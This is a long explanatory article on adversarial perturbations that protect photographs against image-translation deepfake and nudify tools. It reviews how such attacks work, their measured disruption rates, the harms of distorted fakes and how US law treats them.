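# Whether distorting adversarial attacks stop harmful content in image-to-image translation

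## What is the defence meant to prevent, and what would count as success?

Image-to-image translation uses a trained neural network, called a translator, to change a picture. A translator can change a person's hair from black to blond, turn a zebra into a horse, or make a photograph look like a Monet. Most uses are harmless, but the most notorious harmful one turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic picture of the same person naked.

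In 2020 two research groups proposed a defence that works before any fake exists. The owner of a photograph adds a faint, computed pattern to it and publishes only the altered copy. The copy looks ordinary to people, but an image-translation network that processes it produces a smeared or broken picture instead of a convincing fake. Computer scientists call the pattern an adversarial perturbation and call adding it an "attack", because it makes the network malfunction. Whether the distortion prevents harm depends on how the fake would have harmed the person in it.

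### How a translator learns its edit

The translators in this early research were generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN is a pair of networks. The generator, G, takes a picture x and produces a new one, G(x). The discriminator, D, returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance that a picture is real. Training pulls the two in opposite directions over a single quantity:

E[log D(x, y)] + E[log(1 − D(x, G(x)))]

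Here y is a real example of the result that the developer wants from x, and E is the average over the training pictures. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise the sum, so that it scores real results near 1 and generated ones near 0. It also adjusts the generator's weights to lower the sum, so that the generator produces pictures that the discriminator scores as real. After training, the developer no longer needs the discriminator and uses the generator alone to translate pictures.

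This version needs paired images, with a matching y for every x. Pix2pix works this way, as does its successor pix2pixHD, which builds images from coarse to fine and uses discriminators at several scales to get much better image quality. Pairs are hard to collect, and for many edits they don't exist. Hardly anyone has two photographs of the same person that differ only in hair colour, for example. In *Disrupting Image-Translation-Based DeepFake Algorithms with Adversarial Attacks*, one of the two 2020 proposals, Yeh, Chen and colleagues avoided the need for such pairs by training one network to blank out black hair and a second to fill the blank with blond hair.

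CycleGAN does not need paired training images. The developer supplies one set of black-haired portraits and another of blond ones, and trains two generators, G from black to blond and F from blond to black, each with its own discriminator. If the generators were trained only to produce realistic images, G could turn every input into the same realistic blond portrait. Training therefore adds a cycle-consistency loss, which penalises any difference between a black-haired portrait x and F(G(x)), and between a blond portrait y and G(F(y)).

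The penalty has a side effect when many different inputs share one correct output. The visible output then doesn't hold enough information to reconstruct the input. According to *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, the generator encodes the missing information in faint, structured noise that people can't see. Networks of this kind already respond to invisible patterns, so it is less surprising that a protective perturbation can disrupt them.

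StarGAN's generator computes G(x, c) from a photograph x and an attribute c, such as blond hair or greater age, so one network can make many edits. This makes protection harder, because a perturbation computed against "blond" may do nothing against "older". *Disrupting Deepfakes* (Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff, 2020), the other founding proposal, addresses this by computing a single perturbation against all the attributes, either in rotation or together.

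### DeepNude and its successors

DeepNude was a program that turned a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude with one click. Its creator withdrew it in June 2019, shortly after it drew press attention, but the source code was already public. Yeh and colleagues named it as the reason for their work and gave two arguments for acting before a fake exists. First, the detectors of the time looked for swapped faces, while DeepNude changes the body and keeps the original face. Second, even the best detector can only identify a fake after it has been released and the damage to the person has begun.

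None of the early experiments ran on DeepNude itself. Yeh and colleagues trained translators that change hair colour, turn smiles into frowns, remove hair or add glasses. Ruiz and colleagues used facial attributes and expressions, plus street scenes, horses and paintings. In a 2021 follow-up, *Attack as the Best Defense*, Yeh, Chen and colleagues explained that they showed hair colour for ethical reasons. That choice is easy to defend, but it means the GAN evidence applies to fake nudes only by analogy. The analogy is limited because a partly distorted fake nude is more harmful than a partly distorted change of hair colour.

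The misuse has since become an industry. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation in London, identified 181 websites that make nude images or videos from uploaded photographs of real people in *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026). Together they drew over 40 million unique visitors a month, and the largest drew 9 million. Of the 163 sites that appeared to be reachable from the United Kingdom, two checked that users were adults. Most offer some free pictures and then charge for more, sometimes as little as a dollar each. In *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Mantzarlis (2025) valued the trade at up to $36 million a year.

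Nudify tools are also available as phone apps. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, counted 55 on Google Play and 47 on Apple's App Store, with an estimated 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, according to the news site People of Color in Tech (2026). ISD found that by June 2026 the stores no longer returned nudify apps for the search terms that had worked in March. In November, Gangwar (2026) reported in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* that a network of over 400 apps and websites pose as innocent tools and reveal a deepfake generator after installation.

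None of these figures measures how many fakes were made. Someone may download an app that can undress a picture and never use it that way. The best available evidence of actual requests comes from X, where in January 2026 users prompted the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. *BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) cites independent audits in which over half of the image-editing requests involving people were attempts to undress them.

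GANs are no longer the usual tool for nudifiers. Many now mask the body and use a diffusion editor, a model that generates images by removing noise step by step, to fill the masked area with a new body. The aim is still to keep the face and replace the body, as it was with DeepNude.

### Perturbations and who computes them

The word "attacker" is ambiguous in this literature because the defence is itself called an "attack". Some authors use "attacker" for the person defending a photograph and others for the person abusing it, so "protector" and "forger" are clearer terms.

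The protected photograph is x + η, where x is the original photograph and η is the perturbation. The protector keeps η small by setting a budget, ε, which is the most that any single pixel value may change. The same ε allows more or less change depending on the scale of the pixel values. In 2020 Yeh and colleagues used a default of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 51 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Qiwei and colleagues, testing later methods, allow 16/255 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is 8 steps. A defence's success with the larger budget does not show that it would work with the smaller one.

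Yeh and colleagues found that random noise in the input barely affects GAN translators. The protector therefore has to calculate the gradient, which shows whether making each pixel lighter or darker pushes the translator's output in the wanted direction. The protector shifts each pixel one small step that way, trims any change that exceeds the allowed maximum, and repeats; Yeh and colleagues took 100 steps of 0.01. A distorting attack pushes the output as far as possible from the fake that the translator would otherwise make, while a nullifying attack pushes it back towards the original photograph.

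Computing a gradient directly requires knowledge of the translator's internals, and researchers classify protectors by how much they know. In the white-box setting, the protector knows everything, including any treatment, such as blurring, that the forger applies to the photograph before translating it. Ruiz and colleagues use "grey-box" for a protector who has the full model but doesn't know about that treatment. In the black-box setting, the protector can only submit images and look at the outputs. *Protecting Against Image Translation Deepfakes by Leaking Universal Perturbations* (2020) describes this setting for translators as one where the structure, weights and gradients are unknown but the output images are available.

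Black-box is the realistic case, because the people who run such models generally conceal them, as Yeh and colleagues observed in 2021. The protector must then estimate the gradient by repeatedly making slight changes to the photograph, querying the translator and comparing the results. A plain version of this usually needs more than a million queries for one colour image. The 2021 paper offers a faster procedure, but every query still sends the translator a version of the photograph and returns a picture. With a nudifier, those pictures would be attempts at the fake that the protector wants to prevent. The protector could instead train an imitation of the target and compute the perturbation on that. Yeh and colleagues call this morally questionable where the target is unethical, because the protector would be building a second nudifier.

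Timing also favours the forger. The protector can't change the distortion once the photograph is online. The forger then picks the translator and the edit, and can crop, blur or resize the photograph before translating it.

### Three tests for a damaged fake

If the forger runs a protected photograph through a nudifier and gets a damaged picture, the remaining harm depends on whether the unwanted edit is still visible, whether the person is still recognisable, and whether a viewer would believe the picture. An intact fake nude meets all three conditions, but a damaged one can easily meet only the first two. For example, nobody would believe a picture of a naked body with green streaks across it, but the nudity would still be visible and the face could still be recognisable.

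The early papers judge a defence by whether people would believe the image. Ruiz and colleagues count a disruption as successful when the output is corrupted or changed visibly enough that a human observer notices the alteration and will "therefore distrust its source". Elsewhere in the paper they use a looser standard, under which the damage either forces the forger to discard the picture or makes the manipulation evident. These outcomes are very different for the person depicted, because there may be no picture to circulate in the first case, while everyone could still see it in the second.

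To measure success against this standard, Ruiz and colleagues compared the output from the protected photograph with the output from the clean one, pixel by pixel. They counted the defence as successful if the squared-error distance was at least 0.05. They chose this threshold by looking at a scale of example images, on which distortions from that point up were very noticeable. They did not ask a panel of viewers whether they distrusted the images. A large distance can also come from a ruined background as well as from a ruined edit.

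Yeh and colleagues set a slightly more ambitious goal for their distorting attack. They wanted an output "unrecognizable as a portrait picture" and easy to identify as fake. They also saw that the choice of attack depends on the goal. Distorting suits someone who wants to expose the use of a translator, because the damage is easy to spot, while nullifying suits someone who wants the true picture to come through. A year later, in 2021, they warned that a distorting attack on DeepNude might spoil only the background, which a forger can crop away.

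Qiwei and colleagues come closest to measuring harm itself. They score each output for sexualisation, recognisability and naturalness. They measure sexualisation by combining a detector of exposed body parts with a measure of visible skin, and recognisability with a face-recognition network. For naturalness they use PickScore, a model trained on about half a million human choices between pictures. This is the weakest of the three measures, because PickScore rates which images people prefer, not whether they would believe them, and is known to favour sexualised images. They count a defence as successful when all three scores are low, with sexualisation as the primary one. They grant that making the face unrecognisable while leaving the nudity would in theory reduce the harm, but still consider it insufficient.

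They also tested whether ordinary pixel comparisons track success at preventing nudity, using diffusion editors and synthetic people. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of how much two pictures differ, had a correlation of −0.16 with that success, which is close to zero. Colour, texture and background can dominate such a measure even when the person still appears naked. The result may not hold for GANs or for the exact distance that Ruiz and colleagues used, but it is a good reason to check what each "successfully disrupted" image still shows.

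### Does a fake have to fool anyone?

The idea that a fake is harmless once people distrust it has a history. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) traces a decade of detection research to a picture of the threat formed between 2017 and 2019, which centred on public figures, face swaps, mass misinformation and forged video evidence. Nearly all the harm from such fakes depends on people believing them. If a clip showed a minister announcing a war, visible smearing across the minister's mouth would prevent most of the damage, because fewer people would take the clip for real. But by Raza's account, the incidents of 2022 to 2026 were mainly scam calls with cloned voices, emotional-manipulation fraud, and intimate images that people made of their peers.

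The case that harm depends on viewers believing the image is much weaker for intimate images. Kugler and Pace (2021), in *Deepfake Privacy*, asked a representative sample of American adults about pornographic deepfakes made without consent. Respondents judged them extremely harmful and overwhelmingly wanted criminal penalties for making them. Labelling the video as fictional did not reduce the harm they saw, though it did for non-sexual deepfakes. Kugler and Pace concluded that the law should treat deepfake pornography like real intimate images published without consent, and leave non-sexual deepfakes to defamation law, which covers false statements.

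Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, also reads the wider scholarship as placing the central harm in making and circulating a sexual representation of someone without their consent, rather than in deceiving viewers. Forgers' motives are consistent with this. ISD studied requests for such images and the discussions around them, and found that a common motive was to humiliate the target in public. In its analysis, power and control mattered more than sexual gratification. A forger who wants to degrade someone in front of an audience doesn't need the audience to think the image is real.

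Philosophers have sorted the wrongs more finely, and some of them do depend on belief. The Oxford philosopher Kirkpatrick groups existing accounts into psychological or reputational harm to the victim, damage to everyone's ability to trust images and sounds, and the perpetuation of social injustice. Of these the damage to trust plainly requires that fakes be convincing. Reputational harm largely does. Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, describe three further wrongs that split in a similar way:

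- Pornography that fuses parts of different women objectifies them, by creating pliable characters who cannot consent to anything. Nothing in that complaint requires a viewer to be fooled.
- A person may have to speak up in order to deny or correct a fake, when they would rather have said nothing. Rini and Cohen call this illocutionary wronging. A fake that is obviously broken needs less denying, so distortion would help here.
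- Many altered recordings of one life may wear away a person's own memory and sense of self. This requires recordings good enough to compete with memory.

So even with a fake nude, distortion that stops people believing the picture gives the person shown some protection. It weakens the picture as evidence, which reduces any threat to a job or marriage that depends on someone thinking the picture is real. It doesn't prevent exposure, because people can still look at a naked body with a face they recognise.

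Kugler and Pace tested labels, not distortion. A labelled deepfake still shows a flawless naked body, while a distorted one may show a mess. Their result establishes that disbelief alone doesn't remove the harm that people perceive, but it doesn't show how much harm goes away when the body itself is hard to make out. The participants were also members of the public rating a scenario, not victims describing what happened to them. A picture so distorted that the nudity is no longer visible would be a real success, but by the first test, not the third.

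Defenders of the belief standard can also reply that an ugly result deters the forger. Some forgers surely do discard a picture that looks broken, and a discarded picture humiliates nobody. But this only works if the forger gives up. Trying again costs very little, with free trial pictures, a charge of a dollar each after that, and 181 websites to choose from.

### How a distorted fake would fare in law

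Legislators in the United States have mostly defined fakes by whether people would believe they are real, which makes the definitions awkward to apply to a damaged fake. The main federal law is the U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). It makes it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult without that person's consent, if the publisher intends or causes harm. The offence excludes content that the person voluntarily exposed in public and content that is a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years, or three under the separate rule for minors.

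The Act defines a digital forgery as an intimate visual depiction of an identifiable individual that someone has created by technological means, including by altering a real picture. A reasonable person viewing the depiction as a whole must also find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual". Qiwei and colleagues draw their three measures from the legal definition and summarise the Act as having two criteria, exposed anatomy and an identifiable person. Their summary omits the realism requirement, which may well decide whether a distorted fake counts as a digital forgery.

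The streaked nude still shows the naked body and the face, but any reasonable person can see that something is wrong with the picture, so on a plain reading it is not a digital forgery and publishing it is not this offence. A distorting attack meant to protect someone may therefore, if it succeeds by the standard of Ruiz and colleagues, put the picture beyond the reach of the criminal law while leaving both the edit and the person visible.

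The extent of the problem depends on the words "as a whole". The text sets no threshold, and a patch of noise in one corner may not be enough to make a picture distinguishable from an authentic one. A forger who crops the patch away has made a new picture that could fully meet the definition. The Act also has a parallel offence without the realism test, but it appears under a heading about authentic depictions. A prosecutor would have to argue that a software-made nude belongs there even though Congress wrote a separate offence for forgeries.

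The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, which Senator Durbin proposed in the U.S. Senate as an amendment to a defence authorisation bill, would give victims a right to sue. It would go further than the Take It Down Act by covering people who make a forgery without publishing it, if they knew of or recklessly disregarded the lack of consent and the likelihood of harm, and by setting damages at $150,000, or $250,000 where the forgery is connected with assault, stalking or harassment. It would also count a person as identifiable from information displayed with the picture, which would seem to include a name in a caption. A forger therefore couldn't avoid liability just because the translator had distorted the face.

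The proposal is inconsistent about whether it matters that viewers believe the picture is real. One of its findings is that labels do not mitigate the harm, so its definition covers a forgery whatever any label, disclosure or context implies about its authenticity. Yet the definition also requires the picture to be indistinguishable from an authentic one. A flawless fake with "FAKE" written in the post beneath it would count, but one whose damaged pixels reveal the forgery probably wouldn't, even though the viewer knows in both cases that the picture is fake.

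Other provisions don't depend on realism. The Take It Down Act gave online platforms until May 2026 to set up a process for removal requests. A platform that receives a valid request must take the picture down within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. This duty applies to an "intimate visual depiction" of an identifiable individual published without consent, and its wording doesn't include the term "digital forgery". Techdirt's *A Takedown Of The Take It Down Act*, a hostile analysis, criticises the removal system for potentially covering more content than the criminal provisions, but that breadth is welcome for people shown in distorted fakes.

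Even this is uncertain, because the Act takes its definition of "intimate visual depiction" from a 2022 federal law that let people sue over real intimate images. In *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) says it is unsettled whether that law applies to digital forgeries. Courts might infer from the new Act's two separate offences that Congress meant the right to sue to cover only real images. Or they might decide that the older term includes fakes, because the new Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. Under the second reading, someone whose face appears above a visibly distorted nude body could have the picture removed within two days but still have no federal crime to report.

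## How does a distorting attack damage the output?

A distorting attack looks for the perturbation η that moves the translator's output furthest from the normal fake, G(x). In symbols, the protector wants to

maximise L(G(x + η), G(x)), while changing no pixel value by more than ε

where L is a distance between two pictures. Yeh and colleagues compared eight distances and found that plain squaring worked best: take the difference at each pixel and square it. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so one pixel that is wrong by ten units counts as much as a hundred pixels that are each wrong by one.

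The formula counts any difference anywhere in the picture. It has no term for the edit, the person's face or what a viewer would believe.

### Climbing away from the fake

Nobody can solve this problem exactly, because a colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels has almost 200,000 values to adjust and the translator is a deep network. Both founding papers of 2020 approximate the answer with projected gradient descent, or PGD, a standard method for attacking image classifiers. Despite the name it climbs here, since the protector wants the distance to grow. It goes like this:

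1. Run the original photograph through the translator and keep the result, G(x).
2. Add random noise to the photograph, within the budget ε.
3. Run the noisy copy through the translator and measure how far the output is from G(x).
4. Work backwards through the network to find, for every pixel value in the copy, whether raising or lowering it would increase that distance.
5. Move every pixel value by the same small amount in the direction that helps. Only the direction counts, so a pixel with a huge influence moves no further than one with hardly any.
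6. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the range that an image file allows. This is the "projection".
7. Go back to the third step and repeat.

With the settings of Yeh and colleagues, a pixel value can reach its limit in 20 of the 100 rounds. In the remaining rounds, the attack can move the value back if changes elsewhere in the picture mean that doing so would now distort the output more.

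The attack needs random noise because gradient ascent can't start from the untouched photograph. For a squared distance, the gradient at a trial picture x* is 2Jᵀ(G(x*) − G(x)), where J records how strongly each output pixel responds to each input pixel. At the original photograph, x* equals x, so the distance is at its minimum and the gradient is zero, which gives no direction to move in. Adding random noise moves the copy away from this minimum, so that the gradient can guide the next step.

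Ruiz and colleagues also use an iterative variant without the random start. Taken literally, it would never move from its starting point. But a rounding difference between two runs of the network would be enough to get it moving, because the method turns even a tiny gradient into a full-sized step.

The damage comes from how the translator responds to the computed pattern. In *Deep Image Destruction*, Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) attacked 16 networks that turn one picture into another, including CycleGANs, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Random noise of that size degraded the output about as much as the input, but computed perturbations degraded the output far more than the input, except in networks trained to remove noise.

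Two of the networks that sharpen small pictures had the same structure, but the attack did more damage to the one trained against a discriminator. Choi and colleagues reason that GAN training rewards crisp texture, so a network that learns to build it from faint cues will also build it from a perturbation. The damage also depended on the task. Among the translators, the CycleGAN that paints zebra stripes onto horses was the easiest to damage, and the one that turns apples into oranges, mostly by finding red areas and recolouring them, was the hardest.

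### Why the discriminator is a poor guide

Attacks on image classifiers usually target the score that the classifier learned from. The obvious counterpart in a GAN is the discriminator, so Yeh and colleagues looked for perturbations that would make the discriminator rate the output as fake. This hardly worked, because the generator and discriminator had learned together, each adjusting to small changes in the other. By the end of training, the discriminator's gradient reflects only the subtle differences that still separate generated pictures from real ones. Following it produces subtle changes, not the large ones the protector needs.

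They then trained a new discriminator to tell originals from translated pictures, and used it to push the output back towards the originals. On a translator that turns smiles into frowns, the smile remained, but the picture had oily, iridescent spots because the discriminator had learned to detect the smile and not picture quality.

To compare the losses, Yeh and colleagues devised a distortion score:

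score = log(change in the output) / log(change in the input) − 1, or 0 if that is negative

The scores are averages over 50 runs on each of six translators: four CycleGANs, a pix2pix model and a pix2pixHD model. The distorting loss scored between 0.14 and 0.20 on all six. Neither discriminator loss scored above 0.09 on any of them.

The ranking is clear, but the scores are hard to interpret. For a perturbation with a squared distance of 1,000, a score of 0.16 would mean an output distance of about 3,000, or three times as much. For one with a squared distance of 10,000, the same score would mean more than four times as much. The score therefore depends on picture size and pixel scale, which makes it unsuitable for comparisons across papers.

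Yeh and colleagues also tried 100 budgets between 0 and 0.5 on the four CycleGANs. The damage grew with the budget and then levelled off, which they attributed to some inherent robustness in GANs. The limited range of pixel values may also contribute, because it restricts how far the output can change. Beyond a certain point, a larger budget makes the protected photograph uglier but does little more damage to the output. Yeh and colleagues' default of 0.2, or 51 brightness levels, is already more than six times what Choi and colleagues allowed.

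### Disruption rates on a smaller budget

Ruiz and colleagues got strong results with a much smaller perturbation. They set its limit, ε, at 0.05 without stating the pixel scale, but their average errors exceed 1, so pixel values can't run from 0 to 1. On the scale from −1 to 1 that GAN software commonly uses, 0.05 is about 6 brightness levels, an eighth of Yeh and colleagues' default.

*Proactive Defense Benchmark against Deepfake Generation* (Baek, Seo and colleagues, 2026) treats the success threshold of 0.05 as a mean squared error, and the published numbers fit that reading. On that reading, the same conversion gives a typical pixel error of about 29 levels. The threshold does not measure whether the output still shows the unwanted edit.

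The tests used 50 portraits each for StarGAN and GANimation, 50 street scenes for pix2pixHD, and 100 pictures for CycleGAN. GANimation changes facial expressions by setting the strength of individual muscle movements. The protector had full access to every translator, and the iterative attacks ran for 20 steps with a step size of 0.01.

| Translator and task | Disrupted, single step | Disrupted, iterative | Disrupted, PGD | Mean squared error, iterative |
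|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN, facial attributes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.525 |
| pix2pixHD, label maps to street scenes | 96% | 100% | 100% | 1.110 |
| CycleGAN, photographs to Monet | 22% | 100% | 100% | 0.802 |
| CycleGAN, zebras to horses | 21% | 100% | 100% | 0.242 |
| GANimation, expressions | 0% | 34.9% | 30.4% | 0.046 |
| GANimation with ε doubled to 0.1 | 1.5% | 93.9% | 83.7% | 0.098 |

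On CycleGAN, a single step disrupts about a fifth of the pictures, and 20 steps disrupt all of them. Outputs counted as disrupted also vary widely in how damaged they are. StarGAN's typical pixel error was about 157 levels out of 255, which leaves little of the intended portrait, while GANimation's was about 40, even with the doubled budget.

GANimation is probably resistant because its design leaves less of the picture for an attack to damage. It generates new colours for the face and an attention mask that marks where to use them, and it keeps the original photograph elsewhere. The attack success rates for GANimation come from 4,000 attacks, but these used the same 50 portraits with 80 muscle movements each, so the sample of people is small.

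### Away from the fake, or towards something else

The protector could also choose a target image for the output. Ruiz and colleagues tried pushing StarGAN's output towards a black picture, a white one and random noise, and measured how much each result differed from the normal fake. With the iterative attack, the mean squared error was 0.34 for black, 0.69 for white and 0.53 for noise. Pushing the output directly away from the normal fake gave a larger error of 1.57.

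Pushing the output toward a fixed target limits the damage an attack can do. If the target is black, the attack can darken the light parts of a portrait but can't do much to parts that are already dark. An attack with no target can push each pixel toward whichever extreme is further away. With only one step, all the options did about the same damage, because none could move the output far.

Pushing the output away from the original photograph did nearly as well, at 1.44. It takes one fewer run of the translator, because the protector doesn't have to make a clean fake first. It also avoids the flat starting point, since a translated picture already differs from its original. Someone protecting a photograph against a nudifier might well accept slightly less distortion to avoid generating a clean fake nude.

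These numbers measure only distance. A completely black output would hide both the edit and the person, yet it would score far below a garish one that hid neither. Ruiz and colleagues did not measure how black the outputs became, so the experiment doesn't establish whether an attack can produce black outputs, which seem safer.

They also tried corrupting the translator's internal layers instead of its final output, using a method borrowed from attacks on another kind of generative network. The best of 11 layers gave an error of 0.82, while attacking the output directly, with the same budget and ten steps, gave 1.37.

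### When the protector doesn't know the edit

GANimation, like StarGAN, can make many edits, and a perturbation computed for one may fail for another. Ruiz and colleagues cover all the edits with a single perturbation, which they compute in one of two ways:

- The iterative version changes the attribute at every step. The first step increases the damage to one edit, the next step to another, and after the last attribute the cycle starts again.
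- The joint version adds up the damage over all the attributes before each step, then moves in the direction that raises the total. Every step therefore needs a run of the translator for each attribute.

In tests on GANimation with ε at 0.05 and 80 steps, the attack disrupted 45.7% of the outputs when the protector guessed the wrong expression. The joint version disrupted 53.8% and the iterative version 75.6%.

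Oddly, the iterative version also beat an attack computed for the correct expression, which reached 68.7%. Changing the goal at every step may keep the attack from getting stuck, though the paper offers no explanation. The 68.7% is more than double the PGD rate in the earlier test on the same translator with the same budget, probably because this attack had four times as many steps. If so, GANimation seemed resistant in the earlier test partly because the attack was short.

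*LEAT* (2023) attacks the network's internal encoding of the face, so the protector doesn't need to guess the attribute.

With fake nudes, the protector knows which edit to fear but not which translator will make it. To cover several translators at once, Yeh and colleagues added together the losses for their four CycleGANs and computed a single perturbation. It distorted all four outputs, but less than separate attacks did. They suggest that distorting each translator's output requires changing the photograph in a different direction, so the changes partly cancel when combined. A nullifying attack, which tries to make every translator return the original photograph, did not weaken in this way.

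### Distortion by queries alone

All of these results are for a protector who has the translator's weights. *Protecting Against Image Translation Deepfakes by Leaking Universal Perturbations* adapted several methods of attacking classifiers for protectors who can only send queries. It measured how many queries each method needed to push StarGAN's output past the 0.05 threshold, across 200 portraits and five attributes.

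One method estimates the gradient from random patterns. If adding a pattern to the picture increases the damage more than subtracting it does, the method adds some of that pattern. It needed 1,001 queries per attack on average. A cruder method, SimBA, needed only 444. It changes one randomly chosen pixel value by a fixed amount, submits the picture and keeps the change if the damage has grown. Otherwise it tries the opposite change, then moves on to another pixel if that fails too.

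The paper's own method reuses earlier attacks to save queries. In a "leaking" phase, it runs SimBA on ten portraits under each of the five attributes and collects the perturbations. It then uses principal component analysis, a statistical technique, to extract the main patterns they share. For each new portrait, the method tries adding or subtracting these patterns, and goes back to changing single pixels after about 20 tries in a row bring no gain.

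This cut the average by 131 queries per attack, to 313. The leaking phase took 16,147 queries, so it takes about 123 attacks to make up for them. The method would suit a service that protects photographs for many people, but plain SimBA would be better for someone with only one picture to protect.

In *Practical Disruption of Image Translation Deepfake Networks* (2023), Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues reduced the average to 136, and every attack still succeeded. Their version collects its patterns with the gradient-estimating method. Patterns from a few portraits work on hundreds of others, which suggests that the weakness lies more in the translator than in any one photograph. Choi and colleagues found the same with full access to the networks. A single perturbation per network, with a budget of 16 levels, damaged the output for any input and was only slightly weaker than perturbations tailored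 to each picture.

The query-based results need two qualifications. First, they are given as the perturbation's overall size, which can't be converted into a per-pixel limit. SimBA's fixed change of 0.4 is eight times the 0.05 that the full-access attacks allowed, if the pixel scale is the same, but the average perturbation size implies that it changes only roughly 220 values. Second, the evidence for distortion comes from StarGAN alone, which was also the easiest target in the full-access tests. The attack on GANimation was a nullifying one in both papers.

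### Newer attacks and harder translators

Tests on StarGAN, a model from 2018, no longer distinguish strong attacks from weak ones. *Diffusion-Guided Adversarial Perturbation Injection for Generalizable Defense Against Facial Manipulations* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared six earlier attacks with a new one, AEGIS, on 100 portraits from each of three collections. With full access to StarGAN, every attack disrupted at least 99% of the model's outputs.

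AttGAN and HiSD, two other GAN face editors, were disrupted less often. On portraits from CelebA, a standard collection of celebrity photographs, the six earlier attacks disrupted between 17% and 89% of AttGAN's outputs and between 24% and 71% of HiSD's. *Defending Deepfake via Texture Feature Perturbation* (2025) uses the same threshold and reports a similar pattern. The highest disruption rates in its comparison were 100% on StarGAN, 93% on StarGAN's successor, 65% on HiSD and 51% on AttGAN.

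Li and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to the fixed limit, ε, on how much each pixel can change. The perturbation reaches this limit in the few places where a large change would do the most damage, while pixels that hardly matter still pick up noise. AEGIS therefore drops the limit per pixel. It uses a diffusion model to add noise to the photograph and then remove it step by step, making a small change at each step that increases the damage to the translator's output. The denoising softens changes that look out of place.

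AEGIS also computes a second gradient, based on how much the protected photograph differs from the original. When the two gradients conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Defense* (2025) also uses gradient projection to make the attack's changes to the photograph hard to see.

The gains vary by model. On HiSD, AEGIS disrupted 94.5% of outputs for the CelebA portraits, against 71% for the best earlier attack. On AttGAN it disrupted 77.4%, against 89.2% for a 2020 method, the version of the attack by Ruiz and colleagues that allows for blurring. AEGIS also altered the photographs for StarGAN and AttGAN more than that older attack did, by 2 to 3 decibels of peak signal-to-noise ratio. HiSD was the only model on which AEGIS did more damage to the output with a slightly smaller change to the photograph, so that result is the best evidence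 for the argument about budgets.

Plain PGD also still performs well. When Baek and colleagues re-ran it on StarGAN, it produced a mean squared error of 1.37. The attack by Ruiz and colleagues, which in this benchmark does less damage in exchange for surviving blurring and compression, produced 0.30. On StyleCLIP, a GAN editor that follows text descriptions, PGD reached 5.41. Two pixel values between −1 and 1 can't have a squared difference above 4. If Baek and colleagues used that scale, part of the 5.41 must come from raw network values outside the displayable range, so the error in the displayed image is smaller.

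High scores also depend on which translator is attacked. Li and colleagues built a version of AEGIS that needs only queries, and it disrupted 96% of StarGAN's outputs when they computed the perturbations on StarGAN. The same perturbations disrupted only 30% of outputs from FPGAN and 28% from AttentionGAN, two other face editors. Perturbations computed on FPGAN, however, disrupted 86% of StarGAN's outputs. StarGAN is easily disrupted even by perturbations computed on another translator, so success against it is a poor guide to how well the same protection would work against other translators.

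Some attacks transfer better to other models. One is Venom, a 2021 method that trains an imitation of the translator. Venom attacks built against StarGAN disrupted 92% of FPGAN's outputs and 70% of AttentionGAN's, but those built against AttentionGAN disrupted only 43% of StarGAN's outputs and 18% of FPGAN's.

Baek and colleagues found a steeper drop between networks of different kinds. PGD perturbations computed on a diffusion-based face editor produced a mean squared error of about 0.05 on StarGAN, compared with 1.37 for perturbations computed on StarGAN itself. Computing one perturbation against both that editor and a face-swapping network raised the error only to 0.056. The benchmark lists identical figures for two different combined attacks in this test, which looks like a copying error, so the exact values may be wrong. Even so, the gap is more than twentyfold, and the error falls from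 far above the threshold to barely above it.

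## Where in the picture does the distortion fall?

A disruption rate based on the whole picture can't show whether the distortion fell on the body or the background, and only distortion on the body would protect someone from a nudifier. Yeh and colleagues raised this concern in 2021 when they warned that a forger could crop out the distortion and still have a naked picture.

### The evidence behind the cropping claim

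Yeh and colleagues make the claim in one sentence of the introduction to their paper about nullifying attacks. They support it only by citing their 2020 paper, which contains nothing about cropping or damage in the background. In neither paper do they test a distorting attack on a translator that undresses people.

The 2021 paper had a reasonable stand-in for a nudifier, a CycleGAN that the group trained to turn blue shirts red in full-body photographs. A shirt covers much of the area that a nudifier changes, so a distorting attack on this translator would have been a good test of the claim, but Yeh and colleagues used it only for nullifying attacks.

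They ran distorting attacks on four other translators, and the damage looked different each time:

- When the translator turned black hair blond, patches of blond and other colours appeared throughout the portrait.
- When it labelled the parts of a building's facade, the corners often changed from the colour for background to the colour for windows.
- When it labelled street scenes, parts of the road took on the colours for pavements and cars.
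- When it turned night scenes into day, black or white blobs obscured the view.

Only the facades had damage concentrated at the edges, where cropping might remove it. The portraits are much closer to the harmful content at issue, and cropping would do little for a portrait with patches all over it. These are example pictures rather than measurements, and they support the paper's milder remark that distorting attacks give inconsistent results better than its claim about backgrounds.

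A 2020 experiment by Yeh and colleagues also suggests that the distortion falls on the edited region rather than the background. The distorting attack was tested on translators that blank out the hair and then fill the blank, and it made the filling stage fail. The paper did not map the damage, but the failure would presumably show up in the hair, which is the edited region. Nudifiers that mask the body and refill it have a similar design, so an attack on one might well damage the body.

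Cropping removes damage only if it lies outside a rectangle around the person, so a smear between an arm and the torso would stay. Cropping mainly makes the picture more believable, and a forger who wants to humiliate someone may not need that, because a distorted background doesn't hide a naked body.

### Why the attack doesn't choose the location

The attack's loss counts errors on skin and wallpaper alike, so where the distortion falls depends on how the translation model responds to small changes in the photograph.

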